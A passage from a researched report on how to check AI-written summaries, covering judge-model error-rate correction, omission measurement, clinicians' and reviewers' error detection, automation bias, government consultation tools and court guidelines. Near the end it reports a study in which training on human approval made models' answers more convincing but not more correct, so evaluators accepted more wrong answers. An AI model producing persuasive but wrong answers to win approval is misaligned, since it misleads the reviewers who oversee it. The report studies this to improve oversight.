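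Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that nobody requires caseworkers to verify the summary against the transcript, so the quality of this check depends on the caseworker. Both statements can be true, because a caseworker can read a transcript without comparing it with the summary line by line. The pilot's summaries didn't include references to the relevant parts of the transcript, which made comparison harder.

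Illingworth argues that because the 23 minutes are minutes of reviewing the transcript, the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the record. I think this goes a little too far, since people who know roughly what a document contains can often read it faster without skipping anything, and users in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. But the pilot measured how long people took and not what they read, so they may have skipped parts. Participants told interviewers that the summaries hadn't influenced their decisions, but it's hard for people to judge that about themselves.

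Caseworkers can report bad summaries to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. That number can't be turned into an error rate, because it depends on how many caseworkers noticed a problem and reported it. Claimants would often be the best people to spot a missing fact, but Alsherif and Deen say claimants can't see or correct the summaries. According to an answer on Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* page, the department's analysts plan further evaluations. Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend the tool and commission an independent audit of its accuracy in live use.

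### Combining a few human checks with a judge model

A department in this position could also run a judge model on every summary, which would be cheap. The judge's flag rate would be wrong, but the specialists' sample shows roughly how wrong, and the department could use that to correct it. Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and colleagues introduced a general version of this method in 2023 under the name prediction-powered inference. For an error rate, it comes down to one line:

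estimated error rate = judge's flag rate on all summaries + (people's error rate in the sample − judge's flag rate in the sample)

The first term uses the whole collection, so chance hardly affects it. The part in brackets is the correction, which averages the difference between the person's and the judge's verdicts over the sample. The difference is 0 if they agree on a summary, +1 if only the person calls it wrong, and −1 if only the judge does.

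Suppose a tool has written 10,000 summaries and a judge flags 13.2% of them. People check a random sample of 200 and find that 20 are wrong. The judge flagged 19 of those 20, along with 7 of the 180 good ones, for a total of 26, or 13%. The estimate is then:

13.2% + (10% − 13%) = 10.2%

The interval depends on how often the judge and the people disagree:

standard error = √(variance of the differences ÷ 200 + variance of the judge's flags ÷ 10,000)

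Here the judge and the human checkers disagree on only 8 of 200 summaries. The variance of the differences is about 0.039, the standard error is 1.4 points, and the 95% interval is 7.4% to 13.0%. Without the judge, the same 200 checks would give 5.8% to 14.2%. Getting the narrower interval from human checks alone would require checking about 435 summaries.

That judge is right about 96% of the time. With a weaker judge, the method can do harm. The judge from the earlier example, which is right 83% of the time, would flag 23.6% of the collection. In the sample, it flags 17 of the 20 bad summaries and 31 of the 180 good ones, so its labels differ from the human reviewers' on 34 of the 200 summaries.

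| Method, with 200 human checks | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human checks alone | 10.0% | 5.8% to 14.2% |
| Corrected judge, 96% accurate | 10.2% | 7.4% to 13.0% |
| Corrected judge, 83% accurate | 9.6% | 4.2% to 15.0% |
| Same judge with a weight of one third | 9.9% | 6.2% to 13.5% |

The third interval is wider than the first, so the department would have done better to ignore the judge. The correction still removes the bias, but it adds all the noise from the judge's false alarms.

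A later version of the method solves this by multiplying both of the judge's flag rates by a weight between 0 and 1. A useless judge gets a weight near 0, which leaves the human estimate almost unchanged, and a very good one gets a weight near 1. The best weight can be calculated from the sample, and is about one third for the judge that is right 83% of the time. The improvement is then modest, equivalent to doing about 255 human checks instead of 200. For book-length sources, then, estimating the error rate still depends mostly on human checks.

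*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a 2025 paper by Chungpa Lee and colleagues, recommends a related correction based on the share of bad summaries that the judge flags and the share of good ones that it passes. People can estimate both shares from checked examples.

corrected error rate = (flag rate + share of good ones passed − 1) ÷ (share of bad ones flagged + share of good ones passed − 1)

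For the weaker judge this is (0.236 + 0.83 − 1) ÷ (0.83 + 0.83 − 1), which equals 0.10, the true rate in the example. But the result is sensitive to the two shares. If people had estimated both at 80% instead of 83%, the corrected rate would have been 6%. Lee and colleagues therefore say that the interval should include the uncertainty from the checked examples as well as from the collection being tested. If a report gives only the judge's flag rate on 10,000 summaries, the margin of error will be tiny because the sample is large, but it will apply to the flag rate, not the true rate.

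Readers of such a report need to know how many summaries people checked, how they chose them, and how often the judge passed bad summaries and failed good ones. They also need to know whether the checkers could see the judge's verdicts, since seeing them may make people more likely to agree. The correction treats the human verdicts as correct, so the estimate leaves out any error that both the checkers and the judge miss.

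Measuring rare errors takes many spot checks, even with a good judge. If 1% of summaries are wrong, a random sample of 200 will contain about two bad ones, far too few to estimate what share of bad summaries the judge catches. Checking more of the flagged summaries helps if the calculation gives them less weight, but the bad summaries that the judge passed are still scattered among thousands of good ones. The correction applies only to the judge and summariser that people tested. If a supplier updates either model, people have to check a new sample.

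## How can a checker find what a summary leaves out?

Checking every claim in a summary can't show what is missing, because an omission leaves no claim to check. People found omissions in the 2024 summaries of novels only because they had read the books.

Coverage, which researchers also call recall, is the share of the important content that reaches the summary:

coverage = important items that the summary contains ÷ all important items in the source

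Coverage, the share of a source's important points that a summary includes, is hard to measure because it requires a list of everything important in a source that the checker hasn't read. Coverage also depends on the summary's length. A copy of the whole source would score 100%, so the measure is only useful for comparing summaries of similar length.

Even people who have read the source don't fully agree on what a summary needs to include. In *LCFO*, Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues (2024) hired writers to summarise 252 documents and found it hard to define "main idea" for them. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked two clinicians to mark the important omissions in AI-written medical summaries. Their agreement, measured by F1 (where 1 would mean identical lists), was 0.85 for summaries of hospital stays and 0.72 for consultations. The clinicians shared a profession and had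 the same kind of reader in mind, so people with different purposes would probably agree less.

Suppose a public inquiry into an explosion produces a transcript of 300,000 words, or about 15,000 sentences, which would take 21 hours to read. In one sentence, an engineer says that she told the plant's director about a cracked valve two months before it failed. The AI summary leaves that sentence out. Someone writing a history of the plant might not mind, but for a lawyer deciding whether to sue the director, it is the most important sentence in the transcript.

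### Planting content that should appear

One way to get a complete list of the important content is to create the source. For *Summary of a Haystack*, Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) started with a topic, such as three students discussing an exam, and had language models divide it into about nine subtopics and write roughly seven specific statements, called insights, for each. The models then wrote around 100 documents of some 750 words each, working a random selection of insights into each document, so the researchers knew which documents contained which insights. They made ten of these collections, which averaged 93,000 tokens.

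The model being tested has to summarise what the documents say about one subtopic, in bullet points with citations. An insight scores 100 if the summary covers it fully, 50 if partly and 0 if not at all. The citation score is an F1 that compares the documents cited with those that contain the insight. Multiplying the two gives a joint score. Laban and colleagues illustrate this with a summary of the students' advice on stress:

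| Insight | Coverage | Citations | Citation score | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a 5-minute break after every 25 minutes of study | 100 | 1 of 2 correct, 1 of 5 documents found | 29 | 29 |
| Use a meditation app for 15 minutes each morning | 50 | 4 of 5 correct, 4 of 6 documents found | 73 | 36 |
| Do 10 minutes of deep breathing before bed | 0 | none | none | 0 |
| Average | 50 | | 51 | 22 |

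The models in the 2024 test are now old, but their results show why it helps to score coverage and citation separately:

| Summariser | Coverage | Citation | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, all documents | 76.2 | 22.3 | 18.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, all documents | 70.0 | 51.0 | 37.8 |
| GPT-4o, all documents | 66.1 | 16.2 | 11.4 |
| People, relevant documents only | 74.5 | 73.9 | 56.1 |

The human scores come from two people who wrote ten summaries, with up to two hours for each. Their task was easier because they received only about 15,000 tokens of relevant documents. Claude 3 Opus still covered about as much as they did. Its low joint score was due to its citations, which would often have led a reviewer to the wrong document.

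*Summary of a Haystack* doesn't show how much newer models have improved. *Estimating Optimal Context Length for Hybrid Retrieval-augmented Multi-document Summarization* (2025) used the same documents but scored summaries by their overlap with reference summaries, so the two papers' results aren't comparable.

The test also wouldn't show whether a model can pick out something like the engineer's sentence. Every insight appears in at least five documents, so a model could get full marks by reporting only what several documents repeat.

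An auditor could adapt the method by inserting an invented sentence once into each of 40 copies of real transcripts and having the tool summarise them. If 12 of the 40 sentences don't reach the summaries, the tool drops such sentences about 30% of the time, with a 95% interval of 18% to 45%. The rate for real remarks may be higher, because an invented sentence may stand out more. The lawyer would learn from this test that the tool often drops remarks made only once, but not that this transcript contains one.

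### Asking questions that the source can answer

For a real source, the usual substitute for a list of planted facts is a list of questions:

coverage = questions that the summary can answer ÷ all questions

If a checker can answer 12 of 15 questions about the inquiry from a summary of it, the summary's coverage is 80%. Someone has to choose the questions, and that choice largely determines what the score means.

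For LCFO, the writers who summarised each document of about 5,000 words also wrote at least 13 to 15 questions about it. The answers were supposed to cover points in the writers' summaries. Other people then judged whether an AI summary stated, strongly implied or logically entailed each answer. A high score therefore means the AI summary includes what those writers thought important, which may not be what another reader needs.

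In *SQuALITY*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2022) also had people write questions after reading the whole source, in this case science fiction stories of 3,000 to 6,000 words. Each question had to depend on several parts of the story, not on a single sentence or paragraph. That rule makes sense for questions meant to prompt a summary of a story, as these were, but it would exclude any question about the engineer's sentence.

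When nobody has time to read the whole inquiry transcript, a model can write the questions used to check the summary. In *LongSumEval* (2026), a model writes 6 to 12 questions about the document and ranks them by importance. A model then tries to answer each one from the summary alone, and the unanswered questions go back to the summariser as feedback. However, a model that overlooked the engineer's sentence when summarising may overlook it again when writing questions. The quiz rules in *Learning to Summarize by Learning to Quiz* (2025) include "no trivia", and a remark that someone makes once in passing can look like trivia to a model that doesn't know what the reader is trying to decide.

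Feedback also makes the score harder to interpret. Once a summariser has revised its summary to answer ten particular questions, its score on those ten is a poor measure of what else is missing, so the checker needs new questions to measure that.

Scores also depend on the marking standard. *Preserving What Matters* (2026) counts a question as answered if the summary gives a reader enough information to answer it. The paper calls this a softer test than matching facts, and scores tend to be higher. If the summary of the inquiry says that "staff raised safety concerns with management", a reader can answer "Did anyone report a problem before the explosion?" but not "When did the director learn about the valve?"

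Software can also test whether a summary covers one particular fact. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) changes the fact in the source, for instance from "three quarters" of schools to "two thirds", and measures how far this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the summary. The probability should fall more if the summary includes the fact. Given one summary that covered its fact and one that didn't, the method ranked them correctly 71% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. When the researchers subtracted the effect of rewording the source without changing its meaning, accuracy fell to between 59% and 62%. A person can usually do better by reading the summary, which takes a few minutes. Someone still has to choose which fact to check, which is the hard part.

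A lawyer checking a summary of an inquiry transcript can ask when the director learned about the valve without having read the transcript. If the summary doesn't include the answer, either it was left out or nobody at the inquiry gave it. The lawyer then has to search the transcript to find out which.

### Sampling what was rejected

Lawyers face a similar problem when they have to search hundreds of thousands of emails and hand over the relevant ones. Search terms or software select some of the emails and reject the rest. To estimate how much the search missed, reviewers read a random sample of the rejected emails, which is called an elusion test.

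elusion rate = relevant documents in the sample ÷ all documents in the sample

estimated number missed = elusion rate × documents in the rejected pile

estimated recall = relevant documents found ÷ (relevant documents found + estimated number missed)

Suppose the rejected pile contains 90,000 documents, and reviewers find 15 relevant ones in a sample of 1,500. The elusion rate is 1%, and the search missed an estimated 900 relevant documents. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many it found:

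| Relevant documents found | Estimated number missed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| 8,100 | 900 | 90% |
| 600 | 900 | 40% |

A poor search can therefore have a low elusion rate, especially when relevant documents are rare. The 40% is also uncertain, and could be anywhere from about 29% to 52% given the 95% interval for the elusion rate. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in legal document review, warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall. It recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have already marked as relevant or irrelevant, since some of those decisions will be wrong.

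In a patent dispute with O2COOL, Deal Genius tested its rejected pile by reading 2,397 documents from it. Two were relevant, an elusion rate of 0.08%. The pile eventually held 662,502 documents, and Favro estimated in *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute Re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* that about 530 of them were relevant. Because the sample contained only two relevant documents, the 95% interval is wide, from about 70 to 2,000.

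O2COOL then asked for a search for documents that mentioned neck fans and either of two named people. It returned 28 documents, all relevant. Favro, the court-appointed special master, questioned the elusion test partly because none of the 28 had appeared in the sample. But the sample covered only 0.4% of the pile, so it had about an 89% chance of missing all of them. The sample could be used to estimate roughly how much relevant material remained, but a search was needed to find it.

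### Sampling passages of the source

A checker can look for omissions by drawing random passages from the whole source. For each passage, they write down anything the intended reader would need, and then look for it in the summary. The sample has to come from the whole source because the model may have reduced any passage to a few words or to nothing, so there is no separate set of rejected passages to check.

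The inquiry transcript divides into 1,500 passages of 200 words. Reading 100 of them takes about an hour and a half. Suppose 30 contain something the lawyer would need, and the summary covers it in 24 of them. The estimated coverage is 24 ÷ 30, or 80%, with a 95% interval of 63% to 91%. Six of the 100 passages contain something the summary wrongly left out, which suggests about 90 such passages in the whole transcript.

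An organisation that marks omissions leniently, as the Home Office does, could publish this estimate alongside its failure rate. It should also say which reader the checkers had in mind, because a historian and a lawyer would consider different passages important.

The estimate gives more weight to facts that come up often. If 50 passages mention the date of the explosion, a summary gets credit for that date every time one of them is in the sample. A checker who reads isolated passages will also miss things whose importance becomes clear only later. They might read that the director cancelled a site visit in March and see no reason to include it, because they haven't read the page that shows why it matters.

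### Finding one sentence in 15,000

The sample of 100 passages out of 1,500 has a 6.7% chance of including the engineer's sentence. To raise the chance to 95%, the checker would have to read 1,425 passages, which would take 20 hours. The size of a collection hardly affects how much an auditor must read to estimate an error rate. But the chance of finding one particular passage equals the share of the source they read, so a longer source requires more reading.

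Even if the checker happens to draw the sentence, it counts as just one more omission, and estimated coverage falls only from 80% to 77%. The lawyer would consider the summary useless without that sentence, but the formula gives it the same weight as any other missing item.

A targeted search is much more likely to find the engineer's passage. The lawyer can search for the word "valve" and the director's name, and read every match. Favro notes that search terms miss documents that make the same point in different words, and the engineer may have said only "I mentioned it to Paul on the stairs". A model could instead read all 1,500 passages and flag any that suggest who knew about the problem and when. If it wrongly flags 5% of them, the lawyer has 75 extra passages to read, which takes about an hour. If it recognises passages like the engineer's 90% of the time, it has a 90% chance of finding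 hers.

When the same kind of source comes up repeatedly, experts can turn such questions into a checklist. In *Gavel*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) used a list of 26 items that a summary of a lawsuit should include where they apply, such as the filing date, the parties and the terms of any settlement. They gave 12 models the definitions of these items, had them summarise 100 civil rights cases of 32,000 to 512,000 tokens, and compared the results with summaries by legal experts.

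Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but its summaries contained 55% of the checklist information in the experts' summaries. It scored 0.97 out of 1 on filing dates but 0.12 or less on each of the three settlement items. Only eight of the 100 cases had settlement terms, which usually came near the end of the documents. Summary length may explain some of the omissions. The experts' summaries of the longest cases averaged about 1,200 words, while most of the leading models wrote 500 to 800.

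When models searched the documents for one checklist item at a time, in pieces of 16,000 tokens, they recovered on average 28 percentage points more of the information than summaries by five leading models contained. For settlements, the gain was 37 points. While searching, the models also recorded incorrect information, which often stayed on the list as they moved through later pieces, so a person still has to check each entry against the source.

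Some software looks for omissions without a checklist. Lin and colleagues trained a small model on records of thousands of hospital stays to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a clinician would reflect in a summary. For a new patient, the model picks the 100 most likely sentences, and a judge model checks which of them the AI summary doesn't cover. Clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 of the software's ten strongest suggestions per summary, compared with 3.3 when a general language model judged importance. The software costs 3 to 13 cents per summary. Nobody knows what share of all omissions it finds, because clinicians would have had to read the full records to measure that. The small model learned from what clinicians usually include, so it may do worse on something important but unusual.

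Bedi and colleagues had a judge model score every source sentence for importance and for whether the summary covered it. They then set the thresholds so that, with 95% confidence, the system would miss at most 15% of a document's omissions on average. For the three kinds of longer document in the study, this meant flagging 62% to 72% of the source, which saves a reviewer little compared with reading all of it. Because the 15% limit is only an average, the guarantee can hold even when the system misses a critical omission, and it missed at least one omission in 56% to 94% of the long documents.

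The flags did bring more omissions to reviewers' attention. Three clinicians did 75 reviews of summaries of consultations and hospital stays, about half with the system's help. Without flags, they highlighted 50% of the omissions that GPT-5 had identified. With the system, the flags and the clinicians' own highlights together covered 79%, and the reviews took no longer. The clinicians found 22% of the omissions themselves, in addition to those the system had flagged.

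A checklist also can't include what nobody thought of. In the study by Dou and colleagues, 78% of the experts' summaries contained facts outside the 26 items, with an average of 6.8 such facts. Reading a few dozen random passages can reveal missing items, though it will probably miss the decisive sentence. If one passage shows a manager discussing the valve with an outside contractor, the lawyer can add contractors to the checklist and have a model search the whole transcript for anything else the contractors knew.

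## How well do people check when they are asked to?

Audits, checklists and software that flags possible errors all rely on a person to compare part of a summary with part of its source. That person catches some kinds of error far more often than others. Much of the recent evidence comes from hospitals, where doctors review AI-written drafts before signing them.

### What doctors catch in a draft

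*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes an October 2026 trial in a children's emergency department. The 153 children going home were randomly assigned to have staff either assemble their discharge documents from standard templates or start from a draft by an open-weight language model. The analysis covered 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts. Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts before signing.

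| Error in the AI drafts | Number | Caught by doctors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement that the record did not support | 22 | 18 (82%) | 61% to 93% |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 (27%) | 13% to 48% |

The intervals assume that the errors were independent, so they will be too narrow if the model repeated one mistake in several drafts. Even so, the gap is large, and the doctors missed 20 of the 44 errors.

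The difference is probably that an invented statement matches nothing in the record, while a wrongly expanded abbreviation does match something. A doctor who has just seen the child may also know that an invented statement is false without checking the record. Suppose the record says "MS", which can stand for morphine sulfate or magnesium sulfate, and the draft names the wrong one. The doctor sees a drug in the same place in both and moves on.

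Raters judged none of the discrepancies in the final records for physicians to be serious. But with no serious errors in 58 AI-drafted documents, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%, by the rule of three. Families understood the two kinds of document about equally well.

In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave feedback on AI summaries of patients' charts. One summary described a narrowed heart valve as "severe" when it was "moderate" in the chart, an error that could easily have been serious. The patient and the disease were right, so only someone who compared that one word with the chart would notice.

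Hospitals can easily count how much of a draft doctors change, but that amount is a poor measure of safety. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, Yesil's review of AI in hospital paperwork, cites a pilot in which 18% of 356 AI-written notes had omissions and 11.5% had hallucinations. Doctors edited a median of 9% of the text, but that figure doesn't show how many of the errors they fixed. Yesil recommends that hospitals compare the original drafts with the signed versions to see which errors survive. This requires someone to find the errors in the drafts first, without relying on the doctors' edits.

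### Whether reviewing improves the draft

*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) found that doctors' edits improved AI drafts. Seventeen doctors at Kyoto University Hospital prepared discharge summaries and referrals for six simulated eye patients. Eight edited AI drafts and nine wrote the documents themselves, using matching templates. Specialists who didn't know which was which rated the edited drafts above the doctors' own writing on most measures of quality, and the unedited drafts lowest.

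Reviewing a draft saved little time. Writing a summary from scratch took about seven and a half minutes, and editing a draft took about a minute less. Referrals took under three minutes from scratch and nearly a minute longer with a draft. Neither difference was statistically significant, but a draft could plausibly make referrals slower, because the doctors had just finished the summary for the same patient, and writing a few lines from memory may be quicker than checking a draft.

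A larger comparison from South Korea was less encouraging. According to JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine, six emergency physicians produced notes for 50 cases with and without an AI assistant. Completeness averaged 4.03 out of 5 for notes written without the assistant, 4.34 for the raw AI drafts and 4.23 for the drafts after the physicians edited them. The editing made the drafts less complete, though they were still more complete than the notes written without the assistant.

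The physicians may have cut details on purpose, since emergency notes should be short. They also had little opportunity to add anything, because they spent a median of 32 seconds on a note with a draft, enough to read about 130 words. The doctors in Kyoto spent more than six minutes on a summary. Time may not be the main reason for the different results, since the two studies used different documents and AI systems. The Kyoto system used Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small model chosen for speed, and a weak draft leaves more to improve.

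A reviewer with half a minute can spend it where errors are most common, if someone has measured where they occur. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo made errors in summaries of 100 emergency visits. False statements were most common in the plan for the patient's care. Omissions were concentrated in the descriptions of the physical examination and the complaint that brought the patient in. Newer models may make errors in other sections.

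Software flags direct attention more precisely, but people still have to act on them. In the study by Bedi and colleagues, flags brought many more omissions to clinicians' attention, but the share of omissions that clinicians highlighted themselves rose only from 50% to 60%, which could be due to chance. They highlighted only about half of the omissions that the software had flagged. According to an automatic check of the finished summaries, editing removed a similar share of omissions with and without flags. Clinicians also corrected flagged and unflagged hallucinations at similar rates. The study was small, but it suggests that counting the errors shown on a reviewer's screen will overstate how many get fixed.

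### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

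| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists did much worse when the suggestion was wrong, although they had the whole source, a set of images, in front of them and the training to judge it. Rating a mammogram is quite different from checking a summary, though, because it depends on overall judgement, which a suggestion may influence more easily than a search for a particular sentence in a transcript.

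### Links to the source

One remedy is to make the source easier to consult. Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024), in *Traceable Text*, showed people a medical note beside its AI summary. Pointing at a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching passage in the note. Twenty people, most of them from a hospital's patient and family council, answered questions about the notes, half of them with the highlighting and half without. Each question had five options, and readers had to select exactly the correct ones, so a random guess had a 3% chance of success.

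| | Correct without links | Correct with links |
|---|---|---|
| Summary contained a hallucination | 12.5% | 70% |
| Experts had verified the summary | 75% | 90% |

When the summary was wrong, readers with the links gave 28 correct answers out of 40, compared with 5 without them. The smaller improvement on verified summaries could be due to chance. Readers also answered significantly faster with the links.

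The 12.5% is worrying in itself. Notes of this kind run to about 300 words and take little more than a minute to read, and the researchers wrote the questions so that readers would have to notice where the summary and the note disagreed. Yet most readers without links got the answer wrong. If people rely on a faulty summary with a one-page source beside it, they are unlikely to be more careful when the source is a 50-page transcript in another file.

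Krishna and colleagues, by contrast, found that highlighting relevant sentences in the source neither improved annotators' accuracy nor saved time overall. Their annotators had been told to judge every clause, so they were already consulting the source. The patients were trying to answer a question, and the links may have helped mainly by getting them to look at the note at all. If so, links will help ordinary readers more than auditors.

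GPT-4 created the links by matching phrases with passages after it wrote the summary. Experts checked 159 links and found 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 wrong. Most of the wrong links came from hallucinations in the summary, so a link to an irrelevant passage can be a sign of one. An expert took 10 to 25 minutes to check a 150-word summary and its links and propose corrections, about 20 to 50 times as long as the emergency physicians in South Korea spent on a note.

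Links from the summary to the note can't show readers what the summary left out, so the system also works in reverse. Holding down a key highlights every passage in the note that the summary covers, and the reader can look through the rest for anything important. This is practical for a 300-word note, but in a novel nearly everything would remain unhighlighted.

### Passages or explanations

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared links with a more ambitious kind of help. Participants judged details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the details were wrong. The errors were plausible; a model wrote them and a researcher checked them. For example, one article reported that feeding predators cut their raids on nests from 53% to 22%,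 but the false version gave a 35% rise in breeding success.

One group had only the full article. A second had the three paragraphs that shared the most distinctive words with the answer. A third had a language model's explanation of why the answer was appropriate.

Both the paragraphs and the explanations made people faster. People given the paragraphs judged answers about as accurately as people given the whole article, but those given explanations accepted more answers and noticed fewer errors. The explanations seemed to do more harm on complex answers, for which the full article may be the safest option. People remained highly confident with either kind of help, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether the check worked.

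The researchers' prompt for the explanations told the model to justify the answer even when it was false, although the model sometimes objected. The experiment therefore shows the danger of explanations written to defend an answer, but it doesn't test a model told to look for faults. Still, when a user asks a chatbot to explain its own summary, the chatbot is in much the same position as the model in the experiment.

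### When approval becomes the training signal

The errors reviewers miss matter more if a developer then trains the model on their verdicts. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave evaluators three to ten minutes to judge either models' answers to questions about long passages or short computer programs they had written. Although the researchers had not asked the models to deceive anyone, training on human approval made their answers more convincing but no more correct, and evaluators accepted more of the wrong ones than before.

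The experiment's support for that conclusion is disputed. A later review of the study's code attributed much of the effect to bugs in the training setup and, after correcting them in one experiment, found no support for the claim. So the size of the effect in a well-run training process is unknown.

For example, suppose the hospital with the children's emergency department treated the signed documents as correct and used them to train the next version of the model. The doctors had removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements, so the new model would learn to make fewer of them. But they had left 16 of the 22 wrong expansions of abbreviations in place, and the model would be trained on these as if they were correct. After a few rounds, the drafts might contain few unsupported statements but many misread abbreviations. Doctors would approve more drafts with fewer edits, so a hospital that tracked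 only edits would see steady improvement despite the misread abbreviations.

### Agreement between a tool and its reviewers

In all these studies, researchers knew which statements were wrong. When an AI system sorts opinions into themes, there is often no correct answer, so evaluators measure its agreement with human reviewers instead.

The UK government's Consult tool is the best-known case. The government's *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* (2025) describes the tool's first live use, on a Scottish consultation about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. Consult identified themes in the answers to six open questions, Scottish officials checked and refined the list, and Consult then sorted more than 2,000 responses into the refined themes. Because this was a first trial, officials also reviewed every response themselves.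 Against their labels, Consult's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.76.

If the tool and the reviewer assign the same number of labels overall, 0.76 means that each left out about a quarter of the labels the other assigned.

The government says these differences had a negligible effect on how the themes ranked. That is plausible, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. If the tool misses 100 of the 600 responses on a theme and wrongly adds 100 others, the total is still 600. But a concern that only a dozen people raised could disappear without changing the order of the leading themes. Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation* lists better detection of missing themes among the improvements the tool needs. An F1 score can't show that a theme is missing if the tool and the reviewers choose from the same list of themes.

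The government later applied Consult to more than 50,000 responses to the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the water industry in England and Wales. The tool scored 0.79 and 0.82 against human reviewers, who scored 0.74 against each other. These higher scores don't mean that the tool sorts responses better than people do, as a small example shows.

Suppose one reviewer files a response under licensing and cost, and another files it under licensing and training. Each used two labels, and only one matches, so their F1 is 0.5.

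| Labels the tool chooses | F1 with each reviewer |
|---|---|
| Licensing | 0.67 |
| Licensing, cost and training | 0.80 |

Both versions of the tool agree with each reviewer more than the reviewers agree with each other. The first does this by leaving out every theme that anyone might dispute, and the second by including them all. If the response is about licensing and cost, both versions are wrong.

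High agreement does show that replacing a reviewer with the tool changes the results no more than replacing them with another person would. That is enough for some purposes, such as finding the most common concerns. To find out who is right, someone has to reread the responses on which the reviewers and the tool disagreed. They also have to reread a sample of the responses on which everyone agreed, because the reviewers and the tool may all have missed the same thing.

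Digital Government Hub reports that reviewers in the Scottish trial spent a median of 23 seconds on each response, long enough to read about 90 words. Many consultation answers are no longer than that, but a reviewer who spends 23 seconds on a detailed submission can't have read it all. If 23 seconds were also the average, reviewing 50,000 responses would take about 320 hours, or eight to nine weeks for one person. Long submissions would raise the total, but it would still be feasible for people to review every response to an important consultation. The government announced that Consult would soon handle major consultations without this review, and that officials would examine the themes and the sorting through a searchable dashboard.

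Agreement also means less if reviewers see the tool's labels before choosing their own. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation* (2025) reports comparisons made both ways. In one test, the evaluators compared the tool's output with human analysis under blind conditions. In a live pilot, reviewers saw and amended the tool's output, and the evaluators compared the original with the amended version. The second comparison counts every mistake that reviewers overlooked as a correct label. If 20% of the tool's labels were wrong and reviewers corrected half of those errors, the tool would appear to be wrong only 10% of the time.

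The department also examined whether its tool was less accurate for people with certain protected characteristics, a difference that an overall score would hide. It concludes that the tool is accurate. The department and the Alan Turing Institute developed the tool together and evaluated it themselves, so an outside check of the blind comparison would be useful.

### What courts ask of judges

Someone who relies on an AI summary of a court record is usually responsible for any mistakes in it. In Canada, the preamble to *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts* (Felsky and Eltis, 2024) rules out delegating judicial decisions. Felsky and Eltis wrote the guidelines for the Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees the federal judiciary. Eleven courts told the magazine *Canadian Lawyer* that the guidelines shape how their judges use generative AI.

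The council issued a second edition on 20 October 2026. According to *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026), the edition encourages judges to use AI within limits, and an appendix gives examples of appropriate, high-risk and inappropriate uses. A judge doesn't normally have to disclose the use of an AI tool, any more than help from a law clerk. When AI gives only administrative, organisational or editorial help, the judge alone remains responsible for the work. Courts as institutions have to be more open, and should be ready to explain how they evaluated and approved their AI systems, what the systems do, and what safeguards and oversight apply.

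Quebec's courts set stricter limits the month before. Their guidelines allow generative AI for some supporting tasks but don't allow it to replace judicial reasoning, deliberation or the assessment of evidence (Saint-Arnaud, 2026, *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning*).

A judge who uses a summary to find the right page of a transcript is getting help with organisation. If the judge reads the summary instead of the transcript, the model's selection in effect determines which testimony gets the judge's attention. In a case about an explosion, for example, the summary might leave out an engineer's remark about a cracked valve. The judge then can't assess the remark, and being responsible for the judgment doesn't help the judge notice the omission.

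A court that has to explain its safeguards could plant errors and omissions in summaries and measure how many its judges catch, since a rule that judges must review a summary doesn't show how well they do it. It could also give the summary to the parties, who know the record better than the judge and have a strong reason to look for anything in their favour that the summary left out. But if a judge doesn't disclose the summary, the parties have no chance to correct it.

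## Can a second AI help by criticising the summary or arguing against it?

An AI critic reads the source and lists faults in the summary. In a debate, two models defend opposing answers to a question about the source, and a person who hasn't read the source decides between them. Either way, the person checks a few specific points instead of searching for errors unaided.

### What a critic finds

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. In one example, the summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the criticism is that it should mention that the setting is a video game. To check this, a reviewer only has to look for a reference to a game, such as the words "Minecraft Steve" at the end of the story.

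To find out whether the criticisms helped, the researchers asked people to list as many faults as they could in summaries of passages. The passages were 2,048 to 3,840 tokens long and took about six to eleven minutes to read. Some people also saw up to eight criticisms from the model. They listed about 50% more faults than the others and took only slightly longer.

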